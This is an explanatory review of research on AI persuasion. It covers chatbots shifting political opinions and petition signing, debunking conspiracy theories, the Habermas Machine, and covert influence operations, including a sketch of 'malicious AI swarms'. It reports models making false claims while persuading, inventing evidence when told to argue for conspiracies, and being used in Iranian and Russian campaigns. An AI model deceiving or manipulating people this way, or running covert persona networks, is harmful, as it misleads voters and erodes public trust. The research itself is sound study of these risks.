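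A small model can catch up this way because its replies vary in persuasiveness. If the persuasiveness of the drafts follows a bell curve and the judge is perfect, the best of twelve will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, so a model whose drafts vary twice as much gains twice as much from selection. The companies' own models gained only 0.6 points, which the researchers suggest was because their drafts were more alike.

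In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. That is true of the whole system, but its judge was a version of GPT-4o that ran on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could withdraw it. A propagandist who wanted to work entirely offline would have to train an open-weight judge, which the researchers did not try. The data would not be a serious obstacle, since 56,283 conversations would cost about $190,000 at Barnes's price of $3.33 for a ten-minute conversation.

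### More claims, fewer of them true

The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies by varying the prompt. The strategies included storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which a campaigner asks about people's views and listens before arguing. The information prompt, an instruction to lead with facts and evidence, was the most effective. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction, although they may work better when a human uses them.

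Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the changes that produced more claims also tended to make them less accurate. The checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the share was 62% under the information prompt and 78% under the others. The reward model made the Llama models more persuasive and their claims slightly less accurate. Training the Llama models to imitate earlier conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not clearly increase persuasion.

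Lies do not appear to persuade better than the truth. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate and it was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers worked, suggests that persuasive chatbots may be less accurate because a model that keeps adding claims can run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

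In the version published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training raises the effect to 15.9 points, and to 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30%, or about seven, were inaccurate. A typical conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

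A health agency promoting a vaccine cannot tolerate as many errors as a propagandist can, so it has to check every claim or make fewer of them. People countering propaganda therefore cannot make as many claims as propagandists, even though a true claim seems to persuade as well as a false one.

### Candidates in three elections

Most of these statements concerned policies, on which many people have no firm opinion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues studied views of candidates instead. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

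In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shift among voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate was around 10 points. The larger American effect is well below most of the effects on policy views, though it exceeds what researchers usually measure for political video ads. One likely reason the American effects were small is that most Americans already knew a lot about Trump. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about.

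In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate on the right. Giving both sides the same chatbot would therefore not have given them equally reliable arguments. A company that blocked inaccurate claims would have blocked more of them from the chatbots arguing for the right, and might have looked partisan.

### Newer models and campaign advertisements

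Chatbots add to the danger of political persuasion only if they work better than the methods campaigns already use. In the 2025 study that estimated the cost per persuaded voter, a chatbot did about as well as a filmed appeal by a teacher. Newer models have done better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them in two experiments with 19,145 people.

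In August 2025, a short campaign video raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 13.5 points, while chatbots raised it by 20.3 points. The video did about as well as the teacher had in the earlier study, so the gap comes from better chatbots rather than a weaker advertisement. The second comparison, on the minimum wage, is less reliable because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement. Chatbots shifted opinion by 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement, which the researchers took from their earlier study and adjusted for differences between the samples.

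These figures count people who came to agree with the chatbot's position, so they are not directly comparable with average shifts on a 100-point scale.

In the second experiment, run in November 2025 without an advertisement, chatbots argued against whatever view the participant already held. The models almost never refused, though Claude declined to take a side in one conversation. The researchers copied the information prompt word for word from Hackenburg and colleagues and compared it with a plain instruction to persuade. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

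| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the least persuasive of the four models with the information prompt and the most persuasive with the other prompt. The estimates have wide margins of error, and the gains for Claude and Grok could be due to chance. GPT-5's decline is more credible because an older model, GPT-4.1, also declined in the first experiment, from 17.1 points to 12.7. Overall, the information prompt did not make the models more persuasive.

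This conflicts with the British experiments, in which the same prompt was the most persuasive of the eight tested. Chen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their models were newer. The range of topics may also matter. Hackenburg and colleagues covered hundreds of issues, many of them obscure, while the American experiments used two long-debated issues on which new facts may be scarce.

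The two teams also measured information differently. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims, while Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how far each conversation relied on named sources and numbers, and found almost no link with persuasion. Both findings could be right, because a reply can make a dozen checkable claims without naming a source. In the American data, persuasion was most strongly linked to calls to action, such as urging someone to contact their representative. But the persuasion may have led to the calls to action, since a chatbot may be more likely to suggest them to someone who is already changing their mind.

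Lin and colleagues found that a model became much less persuasive when it was forbidden to use facts, which they took as evidence that facts persuade. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may just make the model worse at conversation. The safest reading is that facts often help, but no single prompt brings out every model's full persuasive ability. For example, a safety test that used only the information prompt would have greatly underestimated how persuasive GPT-5 is.

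### Chatbots against champion debaters

People who can reply in conversation are stronger competition for chatbots than advertisements are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had models and people argue for the same ten British policies in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

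| Persuader | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

For the coaching, debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their own conversations had moved someone, and see what the AI would have written at any point. They went on to write longer messages with more claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

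The models' advantage came from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and the advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were randomly assigned to the restricted models, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation. However, the restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. It also does not settle the dispute over the information prompt, since every model arguing for a policy used that prompt.

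As a crude defence, platforms could limit how much and how fast automated accounts write. The result suggests that this might remove most of the accounts' advantage over a skilled human in any one conversation, but it would not limit how many conversations one operator can hold at once.

Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The number of false claims a persuader made had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Mercier argues that people check what others tell them, but these participants were seeing unfamiliar statistics in a chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. They could judge whether an argument made sense, but could not easily tell whether a number in it was real. If audiences cannot filter out false claims, accuracy depends on the people who build and operate the models.

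### Signatures and donations

A shift on a rating scale matters little if people's behaviour doesn't change. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament and electoral reform. To count as signing, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

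Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the chatbot's effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with its effect on signatures (correlation 0.05). The information prompt was among the best at changing attitudes, but it raised signatures by 16.2 points, the least of the eight prompts. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised them by 23.7 points.

The likely reason is that the two effects occur in different people. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A chatbot could therefore help a party by getting its existing supporters to act, even if it converted no one. Experiments that measure only opinions would not detect this effect. However, signing a petition is much easier than voting, and none of these experiments measured turnout.

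The last of the experiments with human rivals found a similar result for donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking with Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on donations.

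### What paid conversations can show

The main objection to all this evidence is that the researchers paid participants for their attention, whereas a voter can delete an unexpected message from a campaign. Many participants continued past the two required turns, which suggests that they found the conversations interesting, but they had still joined the study to earn money. They also heard only one side. In a real campaign, the other party would respond, possibly with its own chatbot.

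Critics also point out that participants generally knew they were talking to a machine. In the British experiments of 2025, the consent form said they might be talking to an AI. This matters less than it may seem, because in the experiments with debaters, nobody told participants whether their partner was human, and the models were still more persuasive. The same researchers cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. The warnings described earlier did help, but they also told people about a model's possible motives.

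Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Some evidence on this comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who surveyed people again five to ten months after they had talked with a model or a human. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Politeness would hardly last for months, so some of the change was real. But most of it had disappeared, and it is unclear from the survey how much of the lost part was genuine opinion that faded.

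All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. A friend, a family doctor or an assistant that someone has relied on for a year might be more persuasive.

### From one conversation to an electorate

A short calculation shows how much depends on reach:

change across the electorate = effect of a conversation × share of voters reached × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a chatbot shifts opinion by 10 points, 5% of voters talk to it a month before polling day, and 40% of the effect lasts. Then the average opinion in the electorate moves by 10 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.2 points. With the 3.9-point shift toward Harris that Lin and colleagues found, it moves by less than 0.1. These are points on an opinion scale, and some people whose opinions shift would still vote the same way. A shift of 0.2 points would matter only in a very close election.

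The cost of persuading 0.2% of the electorate looks manageable. In a country with 10 million voters, that is 20,000 people. At the $48 to $74 per persuaded voter that Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated in 2025, persuading them would cost about $1 million to $1.5 million, compared with $2 million by conventional campaigning. That estimate predates the more persuasive models, which would lower the cost further if reaching people costs the same. The harder part would be getting 500,000 voters to spend perhaps nine minutes each talking politics with a campaign's chatbot.

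By this calculation, reaching more voters would matter more than improving the model. If the next generation of models had ten times the compute and gained 1.59 points from it, the result would rise from 0.2 to 0.23 points. Reaching 10% of voters instead of 5% would double the result to 0.4. A company whose assistant 30% of voters already consulted about politics could move opinion by 1.2 points without improving the model. Its assistant could also talk to the same people again before the effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it, because their experiments measured only how much of it remained after people had stopped talking.

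## Using AI dialogue to correct false beliefs and find common ground

Chatbots that can argue for a policy can also argue against a false belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 Turbo try to talk them out of it. Many psychologists expected facts to fail because they thought such beliefs meet emotional needs or signal group membership. The researchers suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too general to address each person's reasons for believing.

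Participants described the theory in their own words and listed the evidence that had convinced them. The model condensed the theory into one statement, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The model then received their evidence and rating and used these to respond in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

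In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory with the AI than in the control group. In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. These reductions were roughly a fifth of the starting level. In the first experiment, 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief had not detectably recovered ten days or two months later. That is unusual, since more than half of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions disappeared within a month. The effect possibly lasted longer here because people keep hearing both sides of a policy debate but may never again hear a defense of evidence they have learned was wrong, even if it was their main reason for believing the theory.

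The conversations also reduced belief in political conspiracy theories. Belief in fraud in the 2020 presidential election, for example, fell by 10.6 points. Belief fell less, by 5.8 points, among people who considered their theory extremely important to their view of the world. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

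In 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, in which belief still fell by about 20%. The estimates above come from the original version and may shift slightly. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

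### Which part of the conversation matters

Unlike a leaflet, an AI in conversation is patient, fluent and apparently neutral, and it can reply. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these features one at a time to find out which of them changes minds.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
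| Researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| AI could not use evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the ban on evidence clearly weakened the effect. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so some of the other features may still contribute a little.

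Chen and colleagues objected that a similar ban in research on voters may just make a model worse at conversation. That could partly explain the result here too, because the model fell back on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. But the instruction to inform made the model much less warm towards participants without making it less effective, so warmth seems to matter far less than evidence.

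In a second experiment, one written message that answered the participant's own reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. This could make corrections easier to deliver, since a single message could be sent as a reply to a post or an email. The person still has to first explain what they believe and why.

Whether people think they are talking to an AI or a human expert seems to matter little. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, whom many took to be human. The model did equally well in both cases. It lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 10 points but belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, by only 5. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a separate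 team in the Netherlands and Germany, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), concluded that chatbots succeed despite people knowing they are AI.

Correcting false beliefs can also reduce prejudice. In *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, Rand describes an experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced their belief in the theory and improved opinions of Jews among those who had started with an unfavourable view.

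### Theories about last week's news

A model has little evidence to use against a new rumour, whereas conspiracy theories about the moon landings can be answered with evidence from decades of investigation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within 11 days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and within 8 days of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with a model lowered belief by about 7 points in each case compared with an unrelated chat. They also lowered belief more than a list of 15 checked facts did, by 5.6 points after the first event and 6.5 after the second.

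When almost nothing was known about the gunman who shot at Trump, the model gave fewer facts and more often urged people to wait for reliable information. This reduced suspicion without increasing trust in the official account. After the Kirk killing, when more was known, trust in the official account rose by about 5 points.

Evidence is mixed on whether conversations with AI protect people against later rumours. Two months later, when police caught another armed man near Trump, participants who had talked with an AI about the first assassination attempt had about half the odds of other participants of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on belief in conspiracy theories about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan.

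In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the model generated the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered. A model's responses can treat events after its training ends as false. This is a serious weakness in a crisis, because denying a real death would give people who believe a conspiracy theory good reason to suspect a cover-up. Even accurate corrections would come too late for a bank run if they began after three days.

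### When models argue for conspiracies

In all these experiments, the model argued for the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. In three of the study's four experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

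| Model | Change in belief when arguing for (points) | Change when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o as sold | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

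When GPT-4o argued for and against conspiracy theories, the average effects were too close to tell apart, unless the model had to be accurate. Newer models changed people's beliefs more in both directions, with no consistent advantage for either side. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made no real difference, since the commercial version of GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy in 97% of conversations. Participants didn't rate the model down for falsehoods, and in the first two experiments they rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger and more informative than the arguments against. This fits the earlier finding that people in a chat can't tell whether a number is real.

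In the first experiment, large shifts in belief towards the truth were more common than large shifts away from it, which the averages don't show. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a conspiracy mostly persuaded people that it might be real.

The difference was larger when participants wrote mock social media posts. After hearing the case against a theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22. Hearing the case for a theory barely changed what people would post, even when it changed what they believed. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong can damage their reputation. If real posts follow the same pattern, a false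 belief that people got from a chatbot would spread less readily than a correction. However, the participants only imagined posting, and most already had doubts about the theory.

### Accuracy rules and later corrections

The "accurate claims only" row comes from an experiment in which the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The instruction cut the effect of arguing for conspiracies by about two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against them almost unchanged.

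The rule worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the conspiracy, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief in the conspiracy by 14 points. In the rest, the model argued for the conspiracy but was only 64% as effective as it was without the rule. The gap is large, although the researchers recruited the participants for this experiment separately instead of randomly assigning people to a model with or without the rule.

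Hackenburg and colleagues found that permission to invent facts did not make a model more persuasive about policies. The two results are compatible. A policy debate usually has true facts on both sides, so a persuader loses little by using only those. A false theory has fewer true facts in its favour, and an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in these experiments as false. Requiring models to be accurate should therefore favour true beliefs most where one side is plainly wrong.

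The rule does not stop a model from misleading people with true statements. For example, a model could cite the CIA's real mind-control programme as a reason to suspect a present-day one, without mentioning that the original had little success. Fact-checking each claim would not catch this.

Corrections worked well. After hearing the case for a conspiracy, participants learned that the AI might have used false information, and a new copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the fourth, the researchers added the same kind of check after conversations that had argued against conspiracies, and the effect of those conversations persisted. This gives people countering false beliefs an advantage, because a second opinion can undo false persuasion without undoing the effect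 of accurate arguments.

However, the correcting model had a full transcript of the deception and started immediately. Outside an experiment, people may not know they were misled, and only the company that ran the chatbot may have the transcript.

When the researchers told GPT-5.2, a newer model, to argue for conspiracies, it usually argued against them instead, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a capable model that resists such instructions, even from a paying customer. But an attacker needs only one model that complies, and the other three models did so in 88% to 97% of conversations. An attacker could also retrain an open-weight model to comply. More capable models therefore give the truth an advantage only where developers or operators design them to do so.

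### The Habermas Machine

In many political disputes, people disagree about what they want, so there is no false belief to correct. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could help in such cases. Their Google DeepMind system, the Habermas Machine, is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. They tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

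1. About five people each write a short private opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines these predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The counting rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
5. Members rank the leading drafts themselves and write private criticisms of the winner.
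6. The system drafts and selects revised statements in the same way, and the members vote again.

Hackenburg and colleagues used much the same method when they had one model choose the most persuasive of twelve replies from another. The Habermas Machine selects for the approval of everyone in the group, while their method selected for changing one person's mind.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, with training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators were members of the public with brief training, so the result does not show that the system would outperform a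 professional. Its greater advantage may be speed, since it drafts a statement in seconds, while a person takes several minutes.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller camp's share of the group from the larger camp's, so a four-to-one split scores 60 percentage points and a three-to-two split scores 20. Scores rose after people used the machine, but not after they exchanged opinions without a mediator. The researchers found the same convergence in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population, and concluded that bias in the AI did not explain it.

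### Who takes part and who decides

The believers who most need correcting may never talk to a debunking chatbot. Participants in these experiments were paid, but in the Trump experiment 32 people still quit the conversation about the shooting, compared with 3 who quit the chat about cats and dogs. If one believer in twenty had a conversation that lowered their belief by 12 points, average belief among all believers would fall by 0.6 points.

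The experiments suggest that people who seem hard to reach do change their minds once they engage. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that belief fell by about 11 points among people with low trust in AI, and by about 7 among those whose friends and family mostly shared the belief. The difficulty is getting their attention, which is easier for a company whose assistant they already use.

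That company would also decide what counts as a false belief. The chatbot "Uncensored AI" shows how an operator can use this power. According to DCNews' *Chatbotul care răspândește teorii ale conspirației despre Europa*, the ratings company NewsGuard found that the chatbot had blamed Israeli agents for killing Kirk and suggested that Trump had staged the attempts on his life. Influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X shared screenshots of such answers to support these theories.

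Well-meaning operators face the same problem in a milder form. One theory that participants brought to the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues was that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is still disputed. Some conspiracies are real. In their paper on breaking news, Costello, Rabb and colleagues say they would expect and hope that debunking fails against a true conspiracy theory, at least where good evidence for it is available. An accuracy rule helps only if the model has accurate information, which the model that denied Kirk's death lacked. If chatbots showed their sources and indicated uncertainty, users could at least check their claims.

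Mediation carries a different risk, that a statement everyone can accept will leave out what the minority cares about. The evidence is fairly reassuring, since outside judges saw no difference between the machine and human mediators in whether statements included the minority's view. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on the system, notes that the first drafts reflected minority opinions in proportion to the minority's size, and the revised drafts gave them more than proportional weight. But support for the majority's position also grew during deliberation, so a minority can have its objections included and still lose members.

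According to the essay, designers can change the counting rule, for instance to favour the draft whose strongest opponent dislikes it least. Such a rule would protect minorities but could let one person block a statement that everyone else supports. It would also depend on the system's predictions, which may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. People who vote in person can correct wrong predictions about their views, but only for the drafts the system shows them.

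*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. Members of these groups wrote alone and responded to a text rather than to each other. That may be enough for a consultation on the voting age, but neighbours who have to live in the same town after a vote may gain more from hearing each other. AI could still draft the statement they debate.

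## Covert influence campaigns and the prospect of AI swarms

In the experiments described so far, people agreed to talk with one chatbot, but the operators of a covert influence campaign hide who they are. They often try to change people's impressions of what others believe rather than win an argument. Governments ran such campaigns long before language models could write a convincing post, and researchers have measured one closely.

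### Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter

Before the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) estimated that posts from these accounts may have appeared in the feeds of 32 million American users. To see whether the posts changed anyone's mind, they surveyed 1,496 users several times during the election campaign and matched each person's answers with the posts in their feed.

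Exposure was very uneven. One per cent of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans, most of whom probably favoured Trump already, received about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, when the agency was most active, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

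The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their view of how far apart the candidates were, or their vote. In their central estimate, the Russian posts were associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in Trump's vote (90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78).

The study counted staying at home only as part of one combined measure, though later writers sometimes cite it as showing no effect on turnout. It was also observational and covered only Twitter. One per cent of the sample is about 15 people, so the result is weak evidence about how the same posts would affect a wider or less partisan audience. Eady and colleagues add that such a campaign can succeed indirectly, by provoking a domestic reaction to the interference itself.

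### What would make a swarm different

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that the 2016 operation shows the limits of human labour. Staff cost money, post slowly and can try only a few ideas. The paper appeared in *Science* in 2026, and its 22 authors include Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who worked on the conspiracy experiments. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

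- Each agent keeps a persistent identity and a memory.
- The agents pursue shared objectives but vary their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's replies.
- They need very little human oversight.
- They can work across several platforms.

The accounts in an older bot network share an objective but have few of a swarm's other abilities. They repeat a slogan on a schedule so that the platform's ranking algorithm treats the topic as popular. An agent in a swarm might instead spend weeks discussing football in a local group, remember who was friendly, and mention a candidate only when someone complains about bus fares.

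Schroeder and colleagues identify five advances that make AI swarms plausible. Agents can now coordinate without constant central command, adjusting locally and synchronising from time to time, so one operator could run thousands of personas. They can map who is connected to whom, find receptive communities and write in each community's style. Their slang, photographs and posting rhythms can pass for human. They could also use likes and replies to test many versions of a message and spread the best ones faster than any human team. Because they can run continuously, they could stay in a community for years and gradually change how its members talk.

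The claim about testing is weaker than it looks, because a swarm can measure which posts attract likes but not which ones change votes. In the petition experiments described earlier, a chatbot's effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with its effect on signatures. A swarm might therefore become very good at attracting replies without getting better at changing opinions.

### How many voices become a false consensus

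Suppose a swarm plants the same claim in a gardening group, a veterans' forum and a page for young parents. In each, its agents phrase the claim the way members would and like one another's posts. A reader who belongs to two of these groups sees what look like very different people agreeing, and infers that most people agree. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. Some readers then repeat the claim, which makes it more convincing to others.

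The reader's inference would normally be sensible, because agreement among independent people is evidence. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging a claim correctly and they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. On average, the correct answer leads by about 20 votes.

Now an operator adds 20 accounts that all support the wrong answer. None of the 101 people has changed their mind, but the average lead disappears, and the majority is right only about half the time. With 30 such accounts, it is right about 16% of the time.

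The damage is greater if the real people start to copy what they read. When a crowd estimates a number, such as the attendance at a protest, and averages the answers, the number of independent people it is worth is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the size of the crowd and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. If everyone has read the same swarm's posts and ρ is 0.2, then 101 people are equivalent to 101/21, or about five, independent people. At that correlation, even a million people are equivalent to no more than five. Averaging also can't remove an error that everyone shares, and here the swarm's operator has chosen that error.

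The voting example assumes that every account has equal influence. In practice, people give more weight to friends than to strangers, and readers who suspect coordination can discount what they see. A swarm would need to earn some trust before its numbers mattered, which is why persistent identities are central to the definition of a swarm.

### What researchers have documented

Schroeder and colleagues separate documented trends from projections. As evidence of the documented trends, they cite laboratory studies in which language models shifted deep-seated beliefs, and deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also cite pro-Kremlin websites that seem to publish mainly for the crawlers that collect text for language models, a practice called LLM grooming.

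The larger harms are projections. They include thousands of personas run by one operator, millions of small experiments, and harassment that drives people out of public life. In the most extreme case, a swarm would spread so much doubt about electoral commissions and courts that postponing an election would seem acceptable. The researchers say these harms depend on platforms continuing to reward coordinated messages and engagement.

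Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper from October 2026, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. They place AI-enabled campaigns on a ladder with four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. People direct many synthetic accounts, each with its own identity.
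3. Agents change their messages and targets in response to reactions, with less human supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and divide up the tasks among themselves.

By this definition, neither a large volume of AI-written posts nor a set of accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule is a swarm. The researchers treat the fourth level as speculative.

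### Operations exposed in 2026

The operations that companies and researchers exposed in 2026 mostly belong on the lower two levels, and some barely needed AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, describes two campaigns that used ChatGPT, one from Iran and one from Russia.

The operators of the Iranian campaign invented seven Western journalists. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or syndicated almost 100 articles under their names between July 2025 and October 2026. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*, the operators gave ChatGPT an English draft and a publication's submission requirements, approved its edits, and then had it write an email to the editor. One article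 reached the Port St. Joe Star, a Florida newspaper, through a syndication service that its publisher had used for years. The publisher did not check the writer's identity because he trusted the service.

OpenAI could not establish who ran the campaign. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* reports that the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire, so it does not show that the Iranian government ordered the campaign.

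The Russian campaign created a think-tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they worked for, to interview experts and write original reports. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI found evidence that the wider campaign had prompted politicians in several countries to comment. OpenAI rated the campaign five out of six on the Breakout Scale, a measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. This was higher than the rating of any operation OpenAI had previously disrupted. However, the operators' internal reports are poor evidence of their success, because the operators also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for.

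Both campaigns got their reach from people's trust in real institutions and used AI to save labour. Fakti's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* quotes OpenAI as saying that the operations resembled sophisticated operations from before AI. The Iranian campaign scored four on the same scale, although the social media comments it generated got little attention.

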